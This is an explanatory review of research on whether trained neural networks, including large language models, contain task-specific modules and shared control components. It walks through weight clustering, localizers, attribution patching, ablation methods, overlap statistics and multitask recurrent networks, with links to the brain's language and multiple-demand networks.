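# Modules and domain-general control components in trained neural networks

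## What would it mean for a neural network to have modules and a shared control system?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units connected by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones, and nobody decides which unit should do which job. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, gets its abilities mostly from learning to predict the next piece of text. The trained model can correct grammar, add numbers, guess why a colleague is angry and predict that a stack of plates will fall. Researchers have to find out by experiment how it divides that work internally.

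A domain is a family of tasks that plausibly draws on one ability, such as language or social reasoning. A neural network may contain modules, which are sets of parts that matter much more for one domain than for others. It may also contain domain-general components, which are parts that tasks from many domains depend on. Some of these might form a shared system for cognitive control, which means selecting the information and operation that the current task requires and suppressing competing ones. (The term comes from psychology and is unrelated to human control over AI.) A network could have modules, a shared control system, both or neither.

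### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then processes these vectors in successive stages called layers. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each position in the text, which is called the residual stream. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) examined two models in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

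Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head looks up earlier positions and copies information from them. To continue "Anna gave Ben a book, so Ben thanked", for example, a head could fetch the name "Anna". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are what researchers call neurons in a transformer. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and so produces one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to that number. Leaving out some rescaling, the block changes the stream $h$ like this:

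$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

Here $a_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the direction it writes. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Neurons in the same layer interact only through the stream. Because thousands of neurons write into the same vector, a piece of information may lie along a direction that does not correspond to any single neuron. A small set of such directions is called a subspace. The main experimental tool is ablation, which means removing or overwriting the activity of some part (a head, a group of neurons, a subspace) to see which abilities fail.

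### Three meanings of "module"

The word "module" covers at least three ideas, and a network can satisfy any one of them without satisfying the others.

One idea concerns wiring: a module is a group of units with dense connections inside the group and sparse connections to the rest. A standard score for this, Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number that random rewiring would produce. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a small network to see whether modular wiring brings specialised function with it. The network had two halves of 100 units, and each half saw one handwritten digit. The correct output was one digit or the other, depending on whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit. If $p$ is the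 fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually exist, then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two halves with no contact. At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 18% of the possible cross-connections, the halves showed little or no specialisation for their own digits. On two of the three measures that Béna and Goodman used, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than about 1% of the cross-connections left. This is a hand-built toy, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other networks. But a single counterexample is enough to break the inference from wiring to function, and Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, report similar results for several variants of the architecture.

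Uniform wiring also doesn't show that a network lacks modules. All the neurons in a transformer layer read from and write to the same stream, so the basic wiring plan has no obvious divisions. Yet Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that the neurons most important for language and for three kinds of reasoning are mostly different neurons in the same layers.

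A second definition of a module is a group of units that become active for one kind of task. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a small Qwen model into groups and labels each group by the texts that activate it most. The number of modules in this sense depends partly on how many groups the researcher asks for. With 10 groups, one large module covers algorithmic programming, but with 20 it splits into several, including one for code analysis and debugging.

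A unit's activity during a task also doesn't establish that the task needs the unit. In a classifier network, some units respond strongly to one class of input and weakly to the rest. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that this selectivity hardly predicted how much accuracy fell after the unit's removal. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because removing a unit that responds to beds barely changes it but badly damages the recognition of bedrooms and similar classes. The objection is fair, but the correlation was still weak (about −0.22) when researchers looked at the worst-hit class, because some selective units were critical and many were unimportant. The evidence for language leans the other way. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work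 in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Selectivity is a reasonable starting point for finding a module, but ablation is still needed to test whether a task depends on the selective units.

The third idea is that a module is a group of units whose removal harms one kind of task and spares others. This is the most demanding of the three, but it can still mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but these transistors were not specialized for that game. They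 implement simple functions such as addition, and one game happened to depend on a particular transistor when the other two did not.

A network with no specialised neurons may still have specialised subspaces, so whether it has modules depends on what counts as a "part". Suppose a grammar task depends on a quantity $a$, an addition task depends on a quantity $b$, and two neurons carry the mixtures $a+b$ and $a-b$. Removing either neuron spoils both tasks, but removing the direction along which $a$ varies spoils only grammar. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports cases of this in small recurrent networks, whose units feed back on themselves over successive time steps. In one type of network, removing selected units gave a separation score of 0.00 for two unrelated tasks, while removing subspaces found by rotating the axes gave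 0.37.

### The brain networks behind the hypotheses

Many of the hypotheses about language models come from brain imaging. Researchers had long disagreed about whether Broca's area, a patch of the left frontal lobe that Paul Broca named the seat of speech in 1861, serves language in particular or does general work such as memory and control. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) took up this question in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. Forty people read sentences and lists of nonwords in a scanner. They also did easier and harder versions of one or more of six other tasks, including mental arithmetic, memory for locations or digits, and the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour).

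Both camps were right. One subregion responded more to sentences than to nonwords and showed little response to the other tasks. The subregions around it responded more to the harder condition in all seven tasks, whatever the material. In the section called BA45, harder arithmetic raised the signal in the domain-general subregion by 0.49% but barely changed it in the language subregion (−0.02%). The separation was slightly less clear in neighbouring BA44, where the language subregion did respond to harder digit memory and harder Stroop trials.

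The language subregion belongs to a wider language network in the left frontal and temporal lobes. MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*, summarise evidence that this network responds to spoken and written language but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. The domain-general subregions belong to the multiple-demand network. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped it in 449 people using three contrasts: a harder versus an easier memory task, harder versus easier reasoning about shapes, and arithmetic versus stories. Ten areas in each hemisphere formed the core, with 17 more around them.

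The multiple-demand network counts as domain-general because the same areas become more active when very different tasks get harder, but not every kind of difficulty has this effect. In *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations*, Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2018) found that activity barely changed when they made the direction of moving dots very hard to see, but rose as usual when they made the task's rules more complex. That fits a role in organising a task better than it fits a general effort signal. Different tasks can also activate the same area without sharing a code. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that the patterns of activity in these areas depend on whether a rule concerns sounds or images. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions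 in human cerebral cortex* raises the possibility that a region looks general only because it contains several specialised groups of cells.

Two more brain networks supply hypotheses about reasoning. The theory-of-mind network includes the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* found, in samples of 178 and 130 people, that this network responds more to questions about what people think or feel than to factual ones. The intuitive-physics network covers parietal and frontal areas that, according to *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited*, respond more to predicting physical events than to other tasks of equal difficulty. This network's independence is the least certain, because *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*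 found that areas that responded more to physical objects than to social agents also responded more when people had to remember more locations on a grid.

Han and colleagues map their four domains for language models onto these networks. The mapping is awkward for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), which they test as a separate domain but assign to the domain-general multiple-demand network. Kean and Boix-Adsera cite evidence that abstract logic has its own brain network, distinct from both the language and multiple-demand networks. Finding separate "formal reasoning" neurons in a model would therefore not show whether the model has anything like a multiple-demand network.

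Imaging mostly supports the activity sense of "module". For the removal sense, neuroscientists rely on brain damage. In a small study of 19 people with long-standing lesions, MacGregor and colleagues found that damage to two networks had different effects. Greater damage to the multiple-demand network was associated with worse perception of distorted speech, while greater damage to the language network was associated with a weaker effect of recent experience on how people interpreted ambiguous words. A larger study of 227 patients, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, found problem-solving deficits only after frontal damage. This complicates the standard account because the multiple-demand network also extends well into the parietal lobe.

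### Holding, selecting and making available

"Control system" can refer to several jobs. Achterberg, Assem and colleagues (2023), in *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition*, describe the multiple-demand network as a core that receives information from specialised regions, processes it, directs those regions and broadcasts the results. It is useful to distinguish these jobs in a language model.

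Suppose a prompt reads "The red key is in the drawer and the blue key is in the jar", then asks where the blue key is. The model has to hold both pairings and select "jar" rather than "drawer". The next request might be to translate the location, count its letters or say whether it could break, so "jar" has to be available to each of those processes. In psychology, working memory covers the first two requirements, keeping a few items usable and selecting the right one when needed. Global workspace theory is mainly about the third requirement, and describes how a limited store serves many separate processes.

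A transformer's design already provides part of this. Attention heads can look up earlier positions, so the model can hold information without a dedicated store, and later layers can in principle read whatever earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. Showing that information is present, or even readable, is therefore weak evidence for a control system. Stronger evidence would be a part that picks the relevant item across unrelated tasks, or a representation that many different processes actually use.

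### What each picture predicts

Kean and Boix-Adsera describe three ways diverse abilities might arise. The abilities could depend on one broadly shared resource, on specialised mechanisms, or on distributed representations from which the system selects whatever structure the task needs. If they depend on a shared resource, damaging it should impair many kinds of task, starting with the most demanding. With specialised mechanisms, the impairment should stay within a domain. With distributed representations, removing neurons should gradually impair many tasks with little selectivity, although removing the right subspace might still have selective effects. Kean and Boix-Adsera note that these explanations are not wholly exclusive, and two of them already appear side by side in Broca's area.

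An invented example shows why it takes more than one ablation to tell them apart. Three networks, X, Y and Z, each have two parts, A and B. Each network scores 90% accuracy on both a grammar task and an addition task, where guessing would score 50%.

| Ablation | Grammar | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Part A, in any of the three networks | 55% | 88% |
| Part B in network X | 89% | 54% |
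| Part B in network Y | 54% | 55% |
| Part B in network Z | 56% | 87% |

If removing part A of a network harms grammar and spares addition, the result is a single dissociation, which does not prove that A is a grammar module. Three different networks could produce it. In network X, part A is a grammar module, and removing part B harms addition and spares grammar. The two results together make a double dissociation. In network Y, part A is also specific to grammar, but both tasks need part B, so B is a shared component. Network Z has no grammar module. Its two parts do the same work, and grammar needs both, while addition needs only one, no matter which. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly treats a single dissociation as inconclusive and a double dissociation as stronger evidence.

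Part B in network Y may not perform cognitive control, either. Removing any of the 1,560 transistors stopped every game, but that alone doesn't show that they perform control. Removing a part that only formats the answer would also disrupt every task. Kean and Boix-Adsera guard against one version of this problem by asking the same questions with the answer labels changed from 1 and 2 to A and B. They also keep one subspace and remove everything else, to test whether that subspace is sufficient for a task as well as necessary.

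Even a double dissociation between two tasks can arise by accident. For example, disabling one transistor might stop only Donkey Kong from running, while disabling another stops only Space Invaders. Testing more tasks helps to rule out such accidents. If part A really serves language, removing it should also harm language tasks that weren't used to find it. Han and colleagues test this by ablating the neurons found with each of 46 tasks and measuring the damage to the other 45.

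## How do researchers test whether two tasks use the same parts of a network?

To test whether two tasks share parts of a network, researchers list the parts that matter for each task and compare the lists. They can choose candidates based on the network's weights, its activity, or an estimate of each unit's effect on the answer. They then have to ablate the candidates to find out which ones each task needs.

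### Clustering the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the trained weights alone, without running the network on any task. They turned each network into a graph in which every unit is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the nodes into $k$ groups (12 in most experiments), so that strong links tended to fall inside groups. The output is the grouping and a score for it, the normalised cut:

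$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links attached to its units, counting links inside the group twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the link ends attached to its units with probability proportional to link strength, the chance that the link leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by $k$.

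Any network with uneven weights is somewhat clusterable, so Filan and colleagues also clustered 50 shuffled versions of each network, made by shuffling the weights within each layer. Their main test used small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 90% of the weights pruned. The average n-cut, which is lower for more clusterable networks, was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled versions. Training with dropout, which randomly switches units off, widened the gap to 8.35 against 9.25, and each of the ten dropout-trained networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. But the structure was weak even with dropout, since the average chance that a link leaves its group (n-cut divided by 12, the number of groups) was 70%, against 77% for the shuffled versions.

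The result held for some kinds of network and not others. Six larger networks trained on photographs were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but no small convolutional network (a design for images) was more clusterable than all of its shuffles after pruning. The effect also disappeared in the digit networks when they were divided into two groups instead of 12. A few networks had an n-cut near zero only because a few units were disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. The groups also did not clearly correspond to kinds of input. If a network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines gave each kind its own region, it should have been more clusterable than a network trained on either alone. Its n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

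In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what such clusters do by removing the part of a cluster that lay in one layer. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in that layer. More clusters than expected were highly important, but the average cluster often was not. Removing a cluster also almost never concentrated the damage on particular image classes more than removing random groups did. These results are evidence of important groups of units, but not of modules in the removal sense. The method is also awkward to apply to transformers, because their neurons have no direct weights between them.

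### The localizer

A localizer starts from activity instead. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) borrows the contrast between sentences and nonwords that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. The researchers feed a model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, and record every unit's activation for each one. A "unit" in this study is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a layer, not a feed-forward neuron. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position after each layer, which gives 131,072 units.

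The researchers then rank the units by a $t$ value, which divides the difference between the two average activations by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sentences}}-\bar{a}_{\text{nonwords}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240+s^2_{\text{nonwords}}/240}}$$

The $s^2$ terms measure how much the activation varies within each condition, so a unit's rank depends on how consistent its activation is as well as on the size of the difference between conditions. Suppose one unit averages 0.5 for sentences and 0.4 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its $t$ value is about 11. Another unit averages 3 for sentences and 2 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 2. Its $t$ value is only about 5.5, although its difference is ten times larger. The method then selects the top fraction of the ranking. The top 1% of LLaMA-3-8B would be about 1,311 units.

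Some units will rank in the top 1% even if the model has no language network, so the ranking is not evidence of one. The contrast can also pick up any difference between the two sets of stimuli, such as familiar words. AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the lengths of the strings, then tested the selected units on new material. On average, the units responded more to sentences than to scrambled sentences, equations or computer code. This result makes a trivial explanation less likely, but it is still only evidence about the units' activity.

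### Attribution patching

Attribution patching ranks units by their estimated effect on the answer. The input is a set of minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. Han and colleagues use pairs such as "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". They keep a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly and the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

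The slow way to measure a neuron's effect would be activation patching. The researcher runs one prompt, overwrites the neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt, and records how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and the smallest model that Han and colleagues tested has 1.3 million neurons. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe a shortcut that needs just two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive the output is to each internal quantity. For neuron $i$, the score is

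$$s_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $M$ is a measure of the answer. Han and colleagues use the score the model gives to the original answer minus the score it gives to the alternative, before it converts these scores to probabilities. The gradient $\partial M/\partial z_i$ is the change in $M$ per small change in the activation.

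Here are two invented neurons for the "keys" example, with $M$ as the score for "are" minus the score for "is":

| | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| Neuron 2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.028 |

Neuron 2 distinguishes plural from singular more strongly, so a localizer might well rank it first. But the answer hardly depends on neuron 2, so neuron 1 gets an attribution about 21 times as large. Han and colleagues measure activations at the last token of the prompt, add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, and keep the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of all neurons. This gives one list per task, with 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

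The main weakness is that the formula treats the rest of the network as a straight line. If neuron 1's influence levels off as its activation rises, the estimate will be too high. Adding the next term of the expansion shows by how much:

$$M(z+\delta)-M(z)\approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}\,\delta+\frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial z^2}\,\delta^2$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a gradient of 0.40 and a second derivative of −0.2, the first-order estimate of the effect is 0.60, and the second-order term of −0.225 lowers it to about 0.375. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the size of the second term relative to the first as a reliability score. Here the score is 0.225/0.60 = 0.375, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. They found that the curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the neuron, so the shape of the neuron's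 own response predicts the error poorly. Computing the second term directly takes one more backward pass, and a version that makes the change in five steps cut the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

This problem is particularly bad in attention. Suppose a head gives an earlier word an attention weight of 0.001, and a change in some activation raises the match score by 7. With the other scores fixed, the weight would jump to about 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts a rise of only 0.007 because the slope at the starting point is nearly flat. *AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives, and reduces them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only what follows. Han and colleagues score neurons instead of attention heads, but the estimate could still miss a neuron whose effect passes through such a head.

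It is unclear how much these errors matter in practice. In one small model, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27). Yet on two of three tasks for which earlier researchers had mapped the relevant parts, the shortcut identified those parts better than an automated method based on real patching. Han and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which it comes close to the best available methods. It may therefore be good enough to list candidates even when individual scores are inaccurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still cites the adequacy of the linear estimate as an open problem.

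A more basic limitation is that attribution patching finds neurons that carry the difference between two answers, so it could miss a domain-general component that does the same job for both. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts of a pair gets a score of exactly zero, however much the model needs it. For example, a neuron might help the model register that it should answer with a single word. That instruction is the same in both prompts, so the subtraction removes the neuron's contribution.

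### Ablation

In ablation, researchers overwrite the activations of a set of units and measure how much accuracy the network loses on a task. The result depends on what replaces the original activations. Zero ablation sets them to zero. Mean ablation uses each unit's average over a large body of text. Counterfactual ablation uses the values from the other prompt in a minimal pair, so on "The keys on the table" the chosen units would take the values they have on "The key on the table". A related approach trains a mask to switch off the weights that a task doesn't need.

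Setting a neuron's activation to zero may give it a value it never normally takes. If the activation always lies between 4 and 6, zeroing it gives the later layers a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training. The model may then fail because those layers receive unfamiliar input, not because it has lost the neuron's information. Researchers call this the off-distribution problem. Mean ablation disturbs a single neuron less, but holding thousands of neurons at their averages can also produce a combination that never occurs. Han and colleagues prefer counterfactual values because they come from a real run on a similar prompt, but this still leaves the model with some neurons set for one prompt and the rest for another.

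Han and colleagues compared all three in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. In the table, the number before each slash is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain as the ablated neurons, and the number after it is the drop on tasks from other domains.

| Ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
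| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Every ablation method does more damage within the domain than outside it, but the size of the damage depends on the replacement values. Ablating the physical-reasoning neurons causes a 14.9-point drop with counterfactual values and only a 1.8-point drop with averages. The larger drop makes sense because counterfactual values supply evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. We therefore can't infer from it how well the model would perform without those neurons.

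Attribution patching can miss neurons that do the same job for both prompts. The zero and mean tests could in principle detect these neurons, but Han and colleagues applied the tests only to neurons that attribution patching had already selected.

Researchers also ablate the same number of random units to measure how much damage any ablation of that size would do. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three random sets per model from the units that their localizer had not selected. Across ten models, removing the top 0.125% of language units lowered scores on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Falcon-7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1% of its units, but it produced a jumble of joined-up words after losing its top language units instead.

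This control rules out the possibility that losing any 1% of the units would severely impair the model, but it doesn't distinguish language units from units that every task needs.

### Overlap and its chance level

Once each task has its own list of important units, researchers can count how many two lists have in common. The Jaccard overlap of sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of units in both, divided by the number in at least one:

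$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap between two lists of units is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It runs from 0 for lists with no units in common to 1 for identical lists. If two lists of equal length overlap only partly, this value is lower than the fraction of each list that is shared. For example, two lists of 100 units with 50 in common share half their units, but their overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

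Some overlap will occur by chance. Suppose a network has $N$ units and each set is a random fraction $p$ of them. Each set has $pN$ members. A member of $A$ also belongs to $B$ with probability $p$, so on average the sets share $p^2N$ units. Together they contain $2pN-p^2N$ different units, because adding the two sizes counts the shared units twice. The overlap is therefore about

$$J\approx\frac{p^2N}{2pN-p^2N}=\frac{p}{2-p}\approx\frac{p}{2}$$

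when $p$ is small. For the top 0.1% of neurons, this gives 0.05%. In Mistral-Small-24B, the smallest model that Han and colleagues tested, each task's list has 1,311 neurons, and two random lists of that length would share one or two. The average overlap between tasks from *different* domains in this model was 3.2%, which corresponds to about 81 shared neurons.

That overlap is more than 60 times the chance level, but it is not by itself strong evidence for domain-general neurons, because lists of important neurons are far from random samples. They tend to come from the same layers. If every list came from the same quarter of the network, the relevant $p$ would be 0.4% and the chance overlap 0.2%, which explains only a small part of the gap. Some neurons may also have large activations or a strong influence on the output whatever the task, and so appear on many lists. All the tasks require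 the model to produce a next token, and many share a prompt format. Each of these factors could raise the overlap without any shared reasoning or control.

Comparing real lists with each other is a better test. Han and colleagues kept the lists unchanged, shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, and checked whether the real labels gave a larger gap between same-domain and different-domain overlap than the shuffled labels did. A neuron that appears on every list raises both kinds of overlap, so it can't create such a gap. But similar wording among prompts from the same domain could create one, and shuffling the labels doesn't rule that out. Han and colleagues also ran the same procedure on GPT-2, a small early model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. It showed only weak grouping by domain, most of which disappeared when they left out the language tasks. If the wording of the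 prompts alone produced the groups, they should have appeared more clearly in GPT-2 as well.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell whether the subject of a sentence is plural, that information is decodable, but the network may not use it to choose the verb. In the example with two invented neurons, a probe could easily read the plural from neuron 2, since its activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.2 for "key". Yet replacing one value with the other would shift the choice between "are" and "is" by only about 0.03.

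Such information can remain in the residual stream because training rewards correct predictions and doesn't directly penalise keeping it. The model may also use it for something else, such as choosing "they" or "it" in the next sentence, so "used" always means used for a particular output. Even if ablating neuron 2 changes nothing, the model may still rely on a copy of the subject's number in neuron 1.

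The same distinction matters for methods that look for directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. The minimal viable subspace method finds a small subspace that is enough for a task, while the Jacobian lens finds representations that a model is poised to put into words. To test whether two tasks share what either method finds, researchers have to change the representation and see which tasks fail.

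## When do small networks form modules, and what makes them do so?

In a small network, researchers can choose the tasks, so they know in advance which operations two tasks share. They can also change one condition, such as the number of units or the penalty on connections, and retrain the network. This lets them distinguish specialisation from reuse, which are easy to confuse. A network specialises if it uses different parts for different operations. It reuses a part if that part handles the same operation wherever the operation comes up. A shared control system would require reuse, but some networks specialise without reusing parts.

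### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested the two properties separately. They trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask's training rewards accuracy on one chosen subtask and penalises every weight it keeps. This leaves a fairly small set of weights that is enough for the subtask. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and shows what else depended on them. They masked weights rather than units because two operations can pass through the same units while using different connections between them.

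One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. In a feedforward network (one without feedback connections), a mask trained on one operation tended to make the network perform that operation even when the input specified the other. The exact overlap is hard to interpret because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the overlap would be only 1/3.8, or 26%.

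Csordás and colleagues tested reuse by training networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each. One adder could in principle compute both sums. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after removing every weight in the first sum's mask. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Network | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, one sum at a time | 20% | 94% |
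| LSTM, both sums together | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | 4% | 96% |

The networks barely needed the first sum's weights to compute the second, so they had learned addition twice. This happened even when the sums arrived one after the other and a single adder could have handled both.

Another experiment trained a network on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. A new first layer could undo the scrambling and leave the later layers unchanged. Csordás and colleagues reset the first layer for every task to make this easy, but the network mostly used fresh weights until it ran out of spare capacity. They could force it to share the later layers by starting each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, which shows that a shared solution was available but ordinary training didn't favour it.

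They attribute this to the difficulty of moving information around in a standard network. To reuse one adder, the network has to bring $c$ and $d$ to the place that handles $a$ and $b$, then send the result to different outputs. The weights that move the numbers also transform them, so numbers that arrive by two routes are likely to be in different formats.

A transformer's ability to move information between positions with attention heads didn't solve the problem in a related test. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a small transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then trained a mask on a subset of the commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs still appeared in combinations. If the networks had general rules for words like "twice", the mask should have kept the weights for those rules, because the other verbs needed them.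 With the mask applied, both networks became much worse at "jump" in combinations, and the LSTM lost almost half of the output weights for that action. Some weights seem to have served particular combinations of words.

Béna and Goodman point out a weakness of weight masks, which is that a trained mask can find a subnetwork that performs well even inside a random, untrained network. In their experiments, masks worked substantially better on trained networks, so the method picks up something that training produced. The double-addition result is also fairly safe from this objection, because it depends on the network still computing the second sum after the first sum's weights are removed.

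### One memory for several tasks

Recurrent networks trained on tasks from psychology and neuroscience reuse their parts. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks. These included perceptual decisions, working memory, inhibitory control and categorisation, according to the primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020).

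To find groups of units, Yang and colleagues measured each unit's task variance, which is how much its activity varies between the different stimuli of one task. For tasks A and B, the unit's preference is the fractional task variance:

$$\text{FTV}=\frac{TV_A-TV_B}{TV_A+TV_B}$$

A unit scores 1 if it varies only during task A and 0 if it varies equally during both tasks. A unit with a variance of 0.9 during task A and 0.1 during the other task scores 0.8. The trained network's units fell into clusters with similar preferences, 12 in the primer's example. Many more units had mixed preferences when the network learned its tasks one after another instead of together, as *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019) notes. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) applied the same analysis to a recurrent model trained on a set of working-memory tasks and found eight clusters.

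When Yang and colleagues silenced a cluster, the network got worse at the tasks that involved a particular computation and not at others. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, set out to explain why. They trained networks on 15 tasks of the same kind. If $h$ is the activity of all the units and $u$ is the input, the network changes over time like this (leaving out noise):

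$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\sigma(W_{\text{rec}}h+W_{\text{in}}u+b)$$

The $W$ terms are the weights, $b$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is the units' nonlinear function and $\tau$ sets how fast the activity changes. A fixed point is a pattern of activity at which the right-hand side is zero, so the activity stays the same as long as the input does. A network can use fixed points as a memory. For example, it can remember a direction with a ring of fixed points, where each position on the ring stands for one direction. Driscoll and colleagues use "dynamical motif" for a piece of dynamics like this that does a particular job.

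Two of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks require a response after a delay. In MemoryPro the correct response is in the direction of the stimulus, and in MemoryAnti it is in the opposite direction. An instruction in the input specifies the task. The researchers changed this instruction from one task to the other in small steps and traced the network's fixed points at each step. While the stimulus was on, the two tasks led to different fixed points. After it ended, both tasks used the same ring of fixed points, which moved smoothly as the instruction changed. In MemoryAnti, the network had apparently reversed the direction before storing it, so the same ring could store the response direction for both tasks.

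Whether tasks shared structure depended on the computation they required. In a network trained on 15 tasks, several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of states, while two categorisation tasks shared a different memory with just two stable states, one per category. DelayAnti (respond in the opposite direction after a cue) and ReactPro (respond in the same direction at once) seemed to share nothing while the stimulus was on. This last result is less certain, because Driscoll and colleagues traced only one path between the two instructions, and another path might have revealed a connection.

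Silencing groups of units confirmed that the tasks depend on these motifs. Silencing one cluster affected only tasks with a delayed response, because without that cluster the ring could not turn towards the output when it was time to respond.

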